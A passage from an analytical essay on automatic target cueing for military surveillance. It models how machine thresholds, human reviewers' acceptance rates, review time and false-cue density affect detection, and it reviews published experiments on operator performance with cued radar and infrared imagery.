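The ten-target test from the first section shows the best threshold moving. The table gives the net value of each threshold in units of V, with C equal to V and h at 0.95 wherever there is a reviewer:

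| Threshold | No reviewer | f = 0.02, free reviews | f = 0.02, each review costs V/100 | f = 0.2, free reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.6 | −4 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.4 | −42 | 7.5 | 6.9 | −1.7 |
| 0.2 | −380 | 1.7 | −2.3 | −68.5 |

The best threshold is 0.8 or 0.9 without a reviewer, and 0.4 with a good reviewer if review time isn't counted. At 0.4, the machine shows the reviewer 51 false cues along with nine real targets. Deducting V/100 for each review raises the best threshold to 0.6, and having a reviewer who accepts a fifth of false cues raises it to 0.8. A threshold of 0.2 isn't the best in any column, so even a good reviewer doesn't justify flagging everything.

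Botzer, Meyer and colleagues point out in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that cueing systems often let users adjust the threshold. To set it well, a user needs some idea of h and f, including his own.

### A search of 1,000 square kilometres

Suppose a system searches 1,000 square kilometres containing ten targets. It can run at either of the Scientific Advisory Board's two operating points, strict (50% detection, 0.02 false alarms from clutter per square kilometre) or loose (90% detection, 1 per square kilometre). The values of h and f are again illustrative, with h at 0.95.

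| Setting | Reviewer | Correct detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 5 | 20 |
| Loose | None | 9 | 1,000 |
| Strict | f = 0.02 | 4.75 | 0.4 |
| Loose | f = 0.02 | 8.55 | 20 |
| Strict | f = 0.2 | 4.75 | 4 |
| Loose | f = 0.2 | 8.55 | 200 |

The machine produces 50 times as many false alarms at the loose setting as at the strict one. After the better reviewer checks the loose setting's detections, 20 false alarms remain, as many as the strict machine produces alone, and the system finds 8.55 targets instead of five. This is the usual argument for letting a cueing system run at a false alarm rate that would be intolerable in a weapon.

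The case depends heavily on f, the fraction of false cues the reviewer accepts. If f is 20% instead of 2%, the loose system has 200 false alarms, ten times as many as the strict machine with no reviewer. Someone who knew only that "a human reviews every detection" could not tell which value of f applied.

The same reviewer could also check the strict machine's output, and would then pass only 0.4 false alarms. Adding a reviewer and loosening the threshold are therefore separate decisions. With the better reviewer, moving from strict to loose adds 3.8 correct detections and 19.6 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if C is below about a fifth of V. Without a reviewer, the same move adds four detections and 980 false alarms, so C would have to be below about 1/245 of V. The reviewer raises the limit on C by the same factor of 47, but a fifth of V is still a low value for C when a false alarm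 means attacking the wrong thing. If C equals V, the strict setting is better than the loose one, though a setting in between would probably be better than either.

Moving to the loose setting also gives the reviewer 984 more cues to check. If C is a tenth of V, the move gains 1.84 V before subtracting the value of the reviewer's time, so it stops being worthwhile once the time spent on a single review is worth more than about 1/500 of V.

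### When the reviewer also searches unaided

In the two-filter model, the reviewer looks only at what the machine flags. Suppose the reviewer also searches the rest of the image and finds 40% of the targets the machine missed. Detections rise from 4.75 to 6.75 at the strict setting and from 8.55 to 8.95 at the loose setting. Loosening the threshold now gains only 2.2 targets instead of 3.8, so the best threshold is stricter. However, someone has to search 1,000 square kilometres of imagery by eye, which is the work cueing is meant to save.

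Breast cancer screening is a well-studied example of the same arrangement, with software that marks suspicious areas on X-ray films. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, describe two ways to use it. In one, the reader examines the films alone before looking at the software's marks. A cancer is then overlooked only if the software doesn't mark it and the reader doesn't notice it. The reader must still judge correctly whether each area found is cancer, and the software doesn't check that judgement.

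It is tempting to multiply the two miss rates. Strigini and colleagues show that the chance of a joint miss has a second term:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the reader. Suppose the machine misses 5% of vehicles in the open and 30% of camouflaged ones, while the reader misses 10% and 60%. If a fifth of the vehicles are camouflaged, the machine misses 10% overall and the reader 20%. Multiplying these overall rates suggests that both miss 2% of vehicles, but they actually both miss 4%, nearly all of them camouflaged.

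In the other procedure, the reader sees the films and the marks together. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers could be relied on to keep to the first procedure, even when told to, so they also modelled this one. They give the reader one miss rate for cancers the machine has marked and another for cancers it hasn't:

P(system misses) = P(reader misses, given a mark) × P(mark) + P(reader misses, given no mark) × P(no mark)

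In the two-filter model, the reader's miss rate is 1 − h for marked cancers and 1 for unmarked ones. A reader who searches properly will miss fewer of the unmarked cancers, but if they take the absence of a mark as reassurance, they will still miss more than if they had never seen the software's output.

### When the machine and the reviewer make the same mistakes

Shared difficulty also affects false cues. As the previous section described, two munitions running the same software tend to make the same errors. A machine and a person looking at the same image can also do this, though to a lesser degree.

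Suppose a search area contains 9,900 boulders and 100 civilian trucks. The machine flags 1% of the boulders and half of the trucks. A reviewer wrongly accepts 0.5% of the boulders and 30% of the trucks they look at. Tested on all 10,000 objects, the reviewer would make about 80 mistakes, an error rate of 0.8%. But the machine shows the reviewer only 99 boulders and 50 trucks, and the reviewer accepts 15 or 16 of them, nearly all trucks. So f is about 10%, 13 times the rate found in the test. Measuring f therefore requires testing the reviewer on the machine's own false cues.

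The false alarm rates in the 1,000-square-kilometre example leave out the non-target vehicles that the Board's algorithms often mistook for targets. This is a serious gap because these are also the objects a person is most likely to mistake for targets.

Lowering the threshold changes the mix of objects the reviewer sees. Say the machine now flags 10% of the boulders and 80% of the trucks. The reviewer gets 1,070 false cues instead of 149 and accepts about 29 of them, so f drops from 10% to under 3%. The 921 extra cues, nearly all boulders, add only 13 or 14 system false alarms. The extra true cues are probably harder to recognize, since they are targets that scored low, so h is likely to fall too. The best threshold depends on h and f for objects that score close to it, and using averages over all cues can set it too high or too low.

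Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, report that the software's errors in mammography overlapped strongly with those of human readers. The software tended to mark cancers that readers would have caught anyway and to miss most of the cancers that readers missed. In a laboratory task, Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, varied how much the information available to a person overlapped with that available to an automatic alarm. The more the two overlapped, the worse the person and alarm together were at telling normal from abnormal states. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, which Elvers and Elrif thought was probably the more realistic condition.

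A reviewer with a second source of information is therefore more useful than one who looks at the same picture again. If a radar finds a candidate and the reviewer checks it with a video camera, the object has to resemble a target on both radar and video to be accepted.

### How a cue changes the reviewer's own threshold

A reviewer also has a threshold, and a sensible reviewer adjusts it in response to the machine. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) use signal detection theory to describe this for a weapon system that classifies objects and a human who decides whether to engage them.

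In their model, the machine and the human each observe a different property of the object. For each observer, the observed values follow one bell curve for targets and another, equally wide, for non-targets. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, d′. At a d′ of 0, the observer does no better than chance, and at 3 the curves barely overlap. The observer calls the object a target when the likelihood ratio of the observed value exceeds a criterion β. If holding fire has a value of zero, the best criterion is the act-alone threshold, ((1 − p) / p) × (C / V). After the machine's verdict, the human should replace the prevalence p with the precision of the machine's cues if the object was flagged, or with the much smaller share of unflagged objects that are targets if it was not. In the air cargo example with C equal to V, the human's best criterion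 is 100 for an unscreened item, 5.6 for a flagged one and 950 for an unflagged one.

So h and f depend on the machine's threshold even if the reviewer's eyesight and skill don't change. A reviewer who accepts 95% of true cues and 2% of false ones has a d′ of about 3.7. If the reviewer in the 1,000-square-kilometre search has that d′, and C again equals V, the best criterion is 4 at the strict setting, where five of every 25 cues are real, and 111 at the loose setting, where nine of every 1,009 are real.

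| Machine setting | Reviewer's criterion | h | f | Correct detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 93% | 1.3% | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Loose | 4 (not adjusted) | 93% | 1.3% | 8.4 | 13 |
| Loose | 111 (adjusted) | 72% | 0.09% | 6.5 | 0.9 |

With constant h and f, loosening the threshold did not help when C equalled V. Here it does, but only if the reviewer becomes far more sceptical as the cues get worse and accepts losing some real targets as a result. A reviewer who does not become more sceptical lets through 13 false alarms and would have done better with the stricter threshold.

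People seem to move their criterion towards the aid's verdict, but by less than the best amount, according to earlier research described in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022). Alberdi and colleagues suggest that there may also be an indirect shift, in which a mammogram reader who knows that the machine's marks are coming leans towards "no recall" on a doubtful case before seeing them. The aid would then change the reader's first judgement, even though a missing mark never leads the reader to overrule it.

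Douer and Meyer also give an upper limit on what the pair can achieve when their observations are independent:

d′ of the pair ≤ √(d′ of the human² + d′ of the machine²)

A human with a d′ of 3 and a machine with a d′ of 2 can reach a combined d′ of at most 3.6. They usually fall short because a cue labeled only "target" leaves out the machine's score. A box that also displays the score gives the reviewer more information.

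The model's main purpose is to measure how much the human contributes to the outcome. Douer and Meyer start with the uncertainty about whether an object will be engaged, and define the human's responsibility as the share of it that remains once the machine's classification is known. Responsibility is 0 if the classification fully determines whether the object is engaged and 1 if it has no effect. In their calculations, which assume that a fifth of the objects are targets, responsibility falls below 20% when the machine's d′ is more than twice the human's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times the human's. A fully rational human in that position mostly approves what the machine proposes, because the machine is usually right.

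That result assumes the machine and the human use similar criteria. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the human but their criteria differed by more than a factor of ten, the human's share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. Douer and Meyer attribute such gaps to designers and operators who value the outcomes differently. Designers who set a generous cueing threshold create such a gap deliberately, which leaves the reviewer with real decisions to make. However, the measure captures influence, not accuracy, so a poor reviewer who ignores a poor machine gets a high score.

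Douer and Meyer describe the human in their model as a best case, someone who is perfectly rational, fully informed about the machine and under no time pressure. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, had earlier analysed operators who are short of time, such as pilots and control room staff who have an automatic monitor to alert them to possible trouble. In their model, the human and the machine monitor noisy channels that are partly correlated. Designers usually set the alarm threshold to get the best detection and false alarm rates from the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance from the human and machine together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can greatly improve their joint performance.

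The cueing rule also implies that the two settings differ, but its advice to flag generously seems to conflict with Sorkin and Woods's result. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, take that result to show that a human with an alarm may do better than a human alone only when false alarms are relatively rare. The disagreement comes largely from what happens to events the machine doesn't flag. In a wide-area search, the system loses them. A pilot is watching the instruments anyway and may well notice them, so a missed alert does less harm, while each false alert interrupts other work. Both differences raise the best threshold.

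Even in the cockpit, Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments with student pilots got better results from an alert with four false alarms per miss than from one with equal numbers of each. This supports some bias towards false alarms. But 42 of that alert's 58 alarms were correct, so the finding is not evidence about cues that are wrong 99% of the time.

### How much information a cue supplies

Hintz noted that many people assumed cuers helped observers find targets, but nobody had a way to quantify this. He proposed a measure based on information theory for choosing between competing designs, and he classified cuers by the type of information they extract from the image.

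Shannon's standard measure of uncertainty, which Douer and Meyer also use, shows how much the machine's output reduces uncertainty at each threshold. In the ten-target test, 1% of the 1,000 objects are targets, so before the machine reports, the uncertainty about each object is 0.08 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. At the 0.6 threshold, a flagged object has a 40% chance of being a target, and the uncertainty about it rises to 0.97 bits. The object was almost certainly clutter before it was flagged and is now uncertain, which is why it is worth a person's attention. The uncertainty about each of the other 980 objects falls to 0.02 bits. Averaged over all the objects, the machine's output removes half of the original uncertainty at this threshold. It removes 35% at the 0.9 threshold, where it misses six targets, and 16% at the 0.2 threshold, where it flags 400 objects.

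Information is therefore greatest at 0.6, whether or not anyone reviews the output, although 0.6 is the wrong setting for a machine acting alone when C equals V. The calculation does not use C, V, h or f, so it can help to compare two cuers but cannot determine the best threshold for either. Hintz stated that his own measure addressed only the automated part of the problem. A measure of the machine alone gives as much credit for pointing out a tank in the open, which the reviewer would have spotted anyway, as for one under a net.

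## How many false alarms reviewers have time to check

The cueing rule in the previous section assigns a fixed penalty to each review but doesn't limit the number of reviews. Reviewers have limited time, so when cues arrive faster than they can check them, some go unchecked, however small the penalty for each review. The time available therefore limits the acceptable false alarm rate, even where false alarms do no other harm.

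### The review-time ceiling

Suppose a sensor covers a square kilometres per hour and the software produces d false alarms per square kilometre. Reviewers then receive a × d false alarms an hour. If each takes T hours to check and n reviewers work in parallel, they can check n/T an hour, so they keep up only if

d ≤ n / (aT)

At 4,000 square kilometres per hour, the ceilings in false alarms per square kilometre are:

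| Time per check | One reviewer | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 60 seconds | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| 5 minutes | 0.003 | 0.03 |

In the Scientific Advisory Board's 2005 figures, the strict setting gave 0.02 false alarms from clutter per square kilometre and the loose one about 1. For a sensor covering 4,000 square kilometres an hour, the strict setting produces 80 false alarms an hour, too many for one reviewer who spends a minute on each. The loose setting produces about 4,000 an hour, enough to occupy 67 reviewers. The 1,000-square-kilometre example in the previous section did not include review time. The sensor would cover that area in 15 minutes, but one reviewer would need nearly 17 hours to check the loose setting's 1,000 false cues.

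A highly accurate detector can still make more errors than reviewers have time to check. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres of satellite imagery, because it has to judge nearly nine million small overlapping squares. At a minute each, those errors would take about 1,470 hours to check.

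The time a reviewer needs per candidate, T, varies widely between tasks. In an earlier search for missile sites in south-east China, which Cannaday and colleagues summarise, people reviewed about 2,100 candidates in an average of 42 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, one reviewer could keep up with 0.75 false alarms per square kilometre, 50 times the ceiling for one-minute checks. But missile sites are large and have a recognisable layout. A reviewer who has to tell one truck from another, or point a second camera at a candidate, will need longer.

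### Queues and deadlines

The ceiling is an average, and cues don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly T to check, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

wait = T × u / (2 × (1 − u))

Here u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If each check takes one minute, a cue waits an average of 30 seconds when the reviewer is busy half the time, 4.5 minutes at 90% and about 50 minutes at 99%. At the ceiling, u is 1 and the queue grows without limit.

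How long a cue can wait for review depends on the target. See and colleagues note that a mobile missile launcher can move off within three to five minutes of firing. If the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the launcher may well have gone before anyone looks at the cue. Keeping the reviewer busy only 60% of the time cuts the average wait to 45 seconds, but it also lowers the maximum false alarm rate from 0.015 per square kilometre to 0.009. An analyst looking for fixed installations can let cues accumulate during a flight and review them afterwards.

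People also don't work at a constant speed. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) describes research that models the operator as a server in a queue, working at a speed that depends on how busy they have been. Part of that work is about when to release the next task so that the queue stays stable.

### When one sensor has to search and confirm

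Sometimes the same sensor does both jobs. A radar might scan a wide area at coarse resolution, then stop to take a sharper image of each detection. Dougherty gives a simple model of this. The sensor searches for 1/(ad) hours on average before it meets a false alarm, then spends T hours confirming it. The effective coverage rate is therefore

a / (1 + adT)

With a at 4,000 square kilometres per hour and T at 60 seconds:

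| False alarms per km² | Effective coverage, km² per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 0.02 | 1,714 |
| 0.001 | 3,750 |

At one false alarm per square kilometre, the sensor spends more than 98% of its time confirming. Doubling the search rate a would therefore raise coverage only from 59.1 to 59.6 square kilometres per hour, while halving the confirmation time would raise it to 117.

In this model, if targets are equally dense everywhere, the strict setting finds about 16 times as many targets per hour as the loose one. It detects 50% of targets instead of 90%, but covers 29 times as much ground in the same time. The loose setting is better only when the area is limited and there is no time limit. For 1,000 square kilometres containing ten targets, the strict setting finds five in 35 minutes and the loose one finds nine in about 17 hours.

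Dougherty also models a second aircraft that flies from one false alarm to the next while the first keeps searching. False alarms lie roughly 1/√d kilometres apart and one arrives every 1/(ad) hours, so an aircraft that flies directly over each one needs a speed of a√d. At 0.02 false alarms per square kilometre, that is 566 kilometres per hour. One aircraft flying at 200 kilometres per hour would limit the search to about 1,410 square kilometres per hour, less than the single sensor covers by switching modes. At one false alarm per square kilometre, it would allow 200 square kilometres per hour, over three times the single sensor's rate. However, this version counts only flying time and leaves out any time spent looking at the objects.

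Both versions assume that real targets are rare enough to add almost nothing to the workload. They also make a more doubtful assumption, that reviewers reject every false alarm and accept every real target. In the formula, cutting T from 60 seconds to ten at the loose setting raises coverage from 59 to 330 square kilometres per hour with no loss of accuracy, but a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each object instead of a minute would probably make more mistakes.

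### The Global Hawk bottleneck

The Board applied this reasoning to the Global Hawk surveillance drone. Dougherty reports that software working from a single radar image at one-metre resolution had a false alarm rate up to 100 times too high to screen the output of one Global Hawk covering ground at its maximum rate. An analyst would receive more detections than they had time to check. At 100 times 0.015, the rate would be 1.5 false alarms per square kilometre.

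If nobody can lower d or T or hire more reviewers, only a can be reduced. One reviewer who takes a minute per check and receives one false alarm per square kilometre can support 60 square kilometres of coverage an hour, 1.5% of what the sensor in the example can collect. The Air Force made this kind of adjustment in 2005. It limited Global Hawk's tasks to what analysts could handle, which used a small fraction of the drone's capability. It preferred visible-light images by day and infrared at night. It used radar only when neither would work, and then only for small areas in fine detail.

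The Board wanted cueing to let analysts watch more high-priority areas, and fully automatic recognition to process the lower-priority images. It had found ATR not ready to release weapons, but the standard for those images is lower because otherwise nobody would look at them.

The hundredfold gap dates from 2005 and is weak evidence about current software. By 2020, software for at least one kind of target produced few enough false alarms for one reviewer to check. The first-stage detector of Cannaday and colleagues found all 16 known missile sites in a study area of roughly 90,000 square kilometres, with about 0.003 false alarms per square kilometre. That is a fifth of the rate one reviewer could handle at 4,000 square kilometres per hour and a minute per check. This result is for large sites in optical images, though, and finding a truck-sized target in a radar image is harder.

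### What happens to accuracy when reviewers are short of time

Kaza and colleagues measured how people's accuracy changes with the number of cases they receive. Participants watched a simulated radar screen showing moving objects as dots. They clicked on a dot to see details such as the object's speed, altitude and weapons, then followed a printed decision tree to label it hostile or non-hostile. Someone who followed the tree without error would catch 87% of hostile objects and wrongly label 4.6% of the others as hostile. Each participant completed 24 two-minute rounds, with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects per round.

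In preliminary trials, an object took between 9 and 15 seconds. The main results roughly fit a very simple model in which a person takes 12 seconds per object, and so finishes ten in two minutes. Up to ten objects, accuracy stays at the level of the decision tree. Beyond ten, the person finishes ten and the rest get a random label. The model's rates came within ten percentage points of the measured ones:

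| Objects in two minutes | Hostile objects caught | Others labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87% | 5% |
| 12 | 81% | 12% |
| 15 | 75% | 20% |

The random labels came from the experimenters' software, which guessed at every object left over when time ran out. In the fitted model, this guessing accounts for the whole decline, so the experiment is weak evidence that hurried people judge worse and better evidence that they run out of time. In a cueing system where an unchecked cue leads to no action, overload would cause missed targets rather than false attacks. With 15 objects, the reviewer would catch only 58% of the hostile ones but would wrongly accept just 3% of the others.

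The figures also describe only the quicker participants, because the researchers excluded anyone who finished less than 55% of the objects. That rule removed ten of the 28 people in this experiment.

### Choosing which cases to send

If a reviewer can handle ten cases and the machine has 30, it matters which ten the reviewer gets. Kaza and colleagues use a model of the operator to choose. Let q be the machine's probability that an object is hostile, and let h and f be the shares of hostile and non-hostile objects that the person labels hostile, both of which depend on how many cases the person receives. In their experiment a miss cost 12 points and a false alarm 8. The value of referring a case is the expected cost if the machine decides minus the expected cost if the person does:

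value of referral = min(12q, 8(1 − q)) − [12q(1 − h) + 8(1 − q)f]

The machine ranks the cases by this value and refers the top ones. Because h and f get worse as it refers more cases, it repeats the calculation for every possible workload and picks the one with the lowest total loss.

With h at 0.87 and f at 0.046, a case with q at 0.4 has the highest possible referral value, about 4, because the machine's two choices are equally bad at that probability. The value is −0.15 for a case with q at 0.02 and −1.1 for one with q at 0.95. The machine should decide both of these cases, because its answer is nearly certain and a person is more likely to overturn a correct answer than to fix a wrong one.

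To test the rule, the researchers compared it with a blind rule that referred seven randomly chosen cases out of every 30. Over 12 rounds, the 14 participants whose results counted handled 84 cases each under the blind rule and between 70 and 100 under the ranking rule. Costs were significantly lower under the ranking rule. In simulations of 25 problems, they were at least 15% lower every time. A version of the ranking rule that referred a constant number of cases did almost as well, which is useful because swings in workload can tire people.

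Random referral is a weak rival, however. Nobody tested whether the operator model beats simply sending the cases the machine is least sure about.

The rule also lets the machine declare an object hostile without review, which a cueing system for weapons must not do. If the machine can only refer an object or drop it, the rule becomes the previous section's cueing rule with no penalty for reviewing. The value of referral then rises steadily with q, so the reviewer should see the most likely targets first. With these penalties for errors, the machine should drop anything with less than about a 3% chance of being hostile.

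An operator model can also help decide where a drone should look again. Suppose an operator accepts 80% of targets and 30% of non-targets when viewing vehicles from high altitude, and 95% of targets and 5% of non-targets from low altitude. If half the vehicles are targets, a vehicle accepted from high altitude has a 73% chance of being a target, and one accepted from low altitude has a 95% chance. If the drone has fuel for only one return trip, it should revisit the vehicle accepted from high altitude. The trip still takes time away from searching new ground, as confirmation does in the Board's model.

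### Ranking and grouping cues

Ranking cues by score helps a reviewer who runs out of time miss fewer targets, though the number of cues stays the same. In the ten-target test from the first section, the lowest threshold produced 400 cues, ten of them real. A reviewer with time for only 20 would find half a target on average by checking cues in random order, but eight by checking the highest-scoring ones. With ranked cues, the threshold is in effect the score of the last cue the reviewer has time to check, so nobody has to guess in advance how many cues that will be.

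Cannaday and colleagues moved real sites up the list by improving how candidates were ranked. Their first-stage detector produced 354 candidate missile sites, of which 16 were real, with an average rank of 62.8. Adding scores from detectors trained to find parts of a site, such as launch pads and launch vehicles, improved the average rank to 15.9, against 8.5 for a perfect list. At a minute per check, a reviewer working down the list would reach the average real site after about 16 minutes instead of 63, though checking all 354 would still take nearly six hours.

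The Board thought that ranking whole images for analysts would be useful sooner than recognition software. According to Dougherty, such tools would bring large benefits in the near term and help prepare for ATR.

Grouping reduces the number of decisions because a detector that scans overlapping squares usually reports the same site several times. The missile-site detector made 2,079 raw detections, and the software merged neighbouring ones into the 354 candidates, saving the reviewer about five of every six decisions.

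Cues can also go to the reviewer in timed batches. The referral rule needs batches because the machine can't pick the best ten of 30 cases until it has all 30. Larger batches allow a better choice and smooth out the workload, but the first case in each batch has to wait for the last.

### A second machine stage

Another machine can check the cues before a person does. Dougherty describes a pairing in which a sensor with wide coverage and coarse resolution directs a sharper one with a narrow view. The sensors need to exchange little more than a location, so they can be on different aircraft without a fast data link.

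The missile-site researchers did something similar with satellite images. The first stage scanned the whole area at a resolution of one metre, and the detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles examined only the candidates, at half a metre. Besides improving the ranking, these detectors could discard candidates outright:

| | Real sites kept | False alarms | Time to check all, at a minute each |
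|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 16 | 338 | 5.9 hours |
| Second stage, keeping every site | 16 | 39 | 55 minutes |
| Second stage, best balance of errors | 15 | 11 | 26 minutes |

The reviewer spends half an hour on 29 extra checks to keep the sixteenth site. That is worthwhile for something as rare and important as a missile site, but it might not be for one truck among hundreds.

The first stage can produce more false alarms if a second stage removes some of them before review. If the second stage removes about 88% of them, as in the middle row, a single reviewer could support a first stage with 0.13 false alarms per square kilometre instead of 0.015.

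The table probably overstates the method's performance, because Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of features and techniques, ranked them on the same 16 sites, and reported the best. In a new area, that combination might miss a site or two. On the other hand, the results are from 2020, and detectors were improving quickly. The earlier study's network, from 2017, needed about 2,100 candidates to cover the same sites that the newer first stage covered with 354.

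### How much search time cueing saves

Cueing saves time if checking the cues is quicker than searching the ground by eye. If an unaided search takes s seconds per square kilometre and each cue takes t seconds to check, cueing is faster when there are fewer than s/t cues per square kilometre.

Both numbers are available from the searches in south-east China. The search with software took about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than an unaided visual search, so the unaided search must have taken about 57 hours, or 2.3 seconds per square kilometre. At 1.2 seconds per cue, the software would have saved time at up to about 1.9 cues per square kilometre. At a minute per cue, the limit would have been 0.04 cues per square kilometre. Vehicles are harder to find by eye than missile sites, so an unaided search for them would take longer per square kilometre, and cueing could save time at higher cue rates.

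The usual claim for Army sensors is that people with aided recognition acquire targets in about a tenth of the time they need alone. Ratches cites measurements showing this from *Machine Aided Search*, a 1996 conference paper by Reago and Gercken. He gives the ratio without a false alarm rate, which makes it hard to apply elsewhere. He also warns that confusers and clutter can make operators spend too much time examining false alarms, and that performance that is useful in low clutter becomes unacceptable in heavier clutter.

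In at least one experiment, cues saved no time. See and colleagues showed 12 observers the same 180 radar images with and without four cue boxes on each. The observers were no faster and no more accurate with the boxes, only more confident. Each image covered a patch of ground about 600 metres across and always contained the target, so the cues could save little search time. A tenfold saving is more plausible where the alternative is to examine hundreds of square kilometres.

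Even a large time saving may not leave reviewers less busy. Dougherty predicts that cueing may raise the productivity of image analysts (IAs) but "will not reduce IA workload". Sensors could already collect far more images than analysts could examine, so analysts would spend any time saved on images that previously went unexamined. If a better display halves the time per check and commanders respond by doubling the area to be searched, the reviewer is as busy as before and can still handle only the same number of false alarms per square kilometre.

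## How many false cues an operator can see before cueing stops helping

Cues can fail to help even when a reviewer has time to check every one. If an image has one target and eight cue boxes, the reviewer may do just as well ignoring the boxes and searching the image. Researchers have varied the number of false cues per image to find where cues stop helping. The limits they report range from about one to four false cues, and the experiments differ in task and in what they measured.

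### Radar images with up to eight false cues

See and colleagues summarise two early experiments with radar images. Fulkerson (1980) asked observers to find one kind of target at a time: surface-to-air missile sites, depots, convoys or armoured battalions. In the cued conditions, one cue always marked the target, alongside one, four or eight false cues.

Observers were faster and more accurate with one false cue than with no cues, but four or eight false cues brought no significant improvement over no cues. The results with one and four false cues did not differ significantly from each other, so the benefit could end anywhere in that range or shrink gradually. Fulkerson chose a favorable interpretation, that cues can help with up to four false ones and that having fewer brings no further advantage. Observers said afterwards that more than four false cues were distracting and that too few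 were disconcerting.

Jauer, Quinn and colleagues (1986) tested cueing as part of an Air Force programme on radar aids for aircrews. They measured the probability that the operator designated the correct target:

| Condition | Probability of correct designation |
|---|---|
| No cueing | 0.67 |
| Three false alarms per image | 0.67 |
| One false alarm per image | 0.90 |
| No false alarms | 0.93 |

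Increasing the number of false alarms per screen from one to three eliminated the benefit of cueing, but reducing it from one to zero made no significant difference. Jauer and colleagues advised designers to aim for no more than one per screen. The conditions in their programme ranged from low-resolution radar without cueing to higher-resolution radar with cueing. If the cued operators also had sharper images, the cues contributed less than the table suggests, and three false alarms may have made performance worse than no cueing.

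### Which systems users considered worth having

Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) measured opinion instead of performance. In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, they showed observers infrared images with symbols marking possible targets, and asked them to rate the tactical value of the system that had supposedly produced the symbols. After rating an image, the observers could compare it with one showing the targets' actual locations.

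The researchers simulated 16 systems, with 30 displays for each. They combined hit rates of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with four levels of false alarms:

| False alarms per square degree | False alarms per display |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 to 8 |
| 1.0 | 1 to 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.167 | 0 to 1 |

No system was rated much above 60 out of 100. Only two passed 50, and both had the lowest level of false alarms, with hit rates of 0.7 and 0.9. In a second experiment, cutting false alarms further, to 0.067 per square degree, did not raise the ratings. Each display seems to have covered about three square degrees, so false alarms fell from one every two displays to one every five. At that level, the observers cared more about the targets the system missed than about false alarms.

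These ratings are the source of an often-quoted cut-off, a hit rate of at least 0.7 with at most 0.167 false alarms per square degree. The cut-off depends on treating the midpoint of the scale as the boundary between useful and useless, although observers gave all 16 systems at least some value. Becker and colleagues also did not test whether the systems people liked best helped them find more targets.

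### Aids that make few errors

In two experiments by Entin and colleagues, cueing helped in every condition, but there were always few false cues. In the first (1996), participants searched simulated scenes of seven to ten black silhouettes, about half of them targets. The software marked 90% of the targets and either 10% or 40% of the other objects, which is roughly 0.4 or 1.7 false cues per scene. Participants detected targets better with either version than without cueing, and best with the more accurate one.

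Extra information about each cue was useful only if the software was accurate. One version listed the three target types that best matched the object. It gave the best results of the three designs when 10% of non-targets set off a cue, and the worst when 40% did. Most participants said that under time pressure they would prefer a single best match with a confidence rating. Entin and Entin (1997) tested that design and again found that participants were more accurate with the aid, but decisions took about 25% longer, perhaps because participants had to call up the extra information.

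Three studies from the US Naval Weapons Center varied how often a label was wrong instead of how many boxes appeared. Participants chose which of seven classes of ship an infrared image showed, and software suggested a label. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) found that people did better with suggestions that were right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time than with none. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) found significant gains only at 70% and 90%, and the best aid saved just 0.3 seconds. Adams (1991) found the largest gain when the aid was accurate and the image badly distorted. These results are weak evidence about how many false boxes a person can handle, because a wrong label doesn't send the eye to the wrong place.

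### Four cues on every image

The experiment by See and colleagues mentioned in the previous section also shows that the kind of false cue matters. Its 12 observers saw the same 180 radar images with and without cues. None had operational experience with radar, although nine had taken part in earlier studies that used such images. Each image showed three vehicles parked close together on a Florida test range: the Scud launcher, the MAN truck that resembled it, and a Zil communications van. The observers had to click on the launcher and rate their confidence from 1 to 6.

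The cueing software had reported between zero and 51 candidates per image. The researchers displayed only the four strongest because they believed operators would not tolerate more than four false alarms. They selected the images so that the cues marked no vehicles in a third of them, the launcher and the truck in another third, and all three vehicles in the rest. The remaining cues fell on background. During the cued trials, observers could switch the boxes off and click anywhere in the image.

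Overall, accuracy was 79% and a correct answer took about 5.5 seconds, both with and without cues. Average confidence rose from 4.1 without cues to 4.4 with them. At the most cluttered site, which had scattered pines and scrub, confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 with cues, while accuracy went from 63% to 62%.

The researchers then split the cued images by what the boxes marked:

| | Open ground | Treeline | Scattered trees | All sites | Seconds per correct answer | Confidence |
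|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Four cues, none on a vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Cues on launcher and truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Cues on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% | 4.2 | 4.7 |

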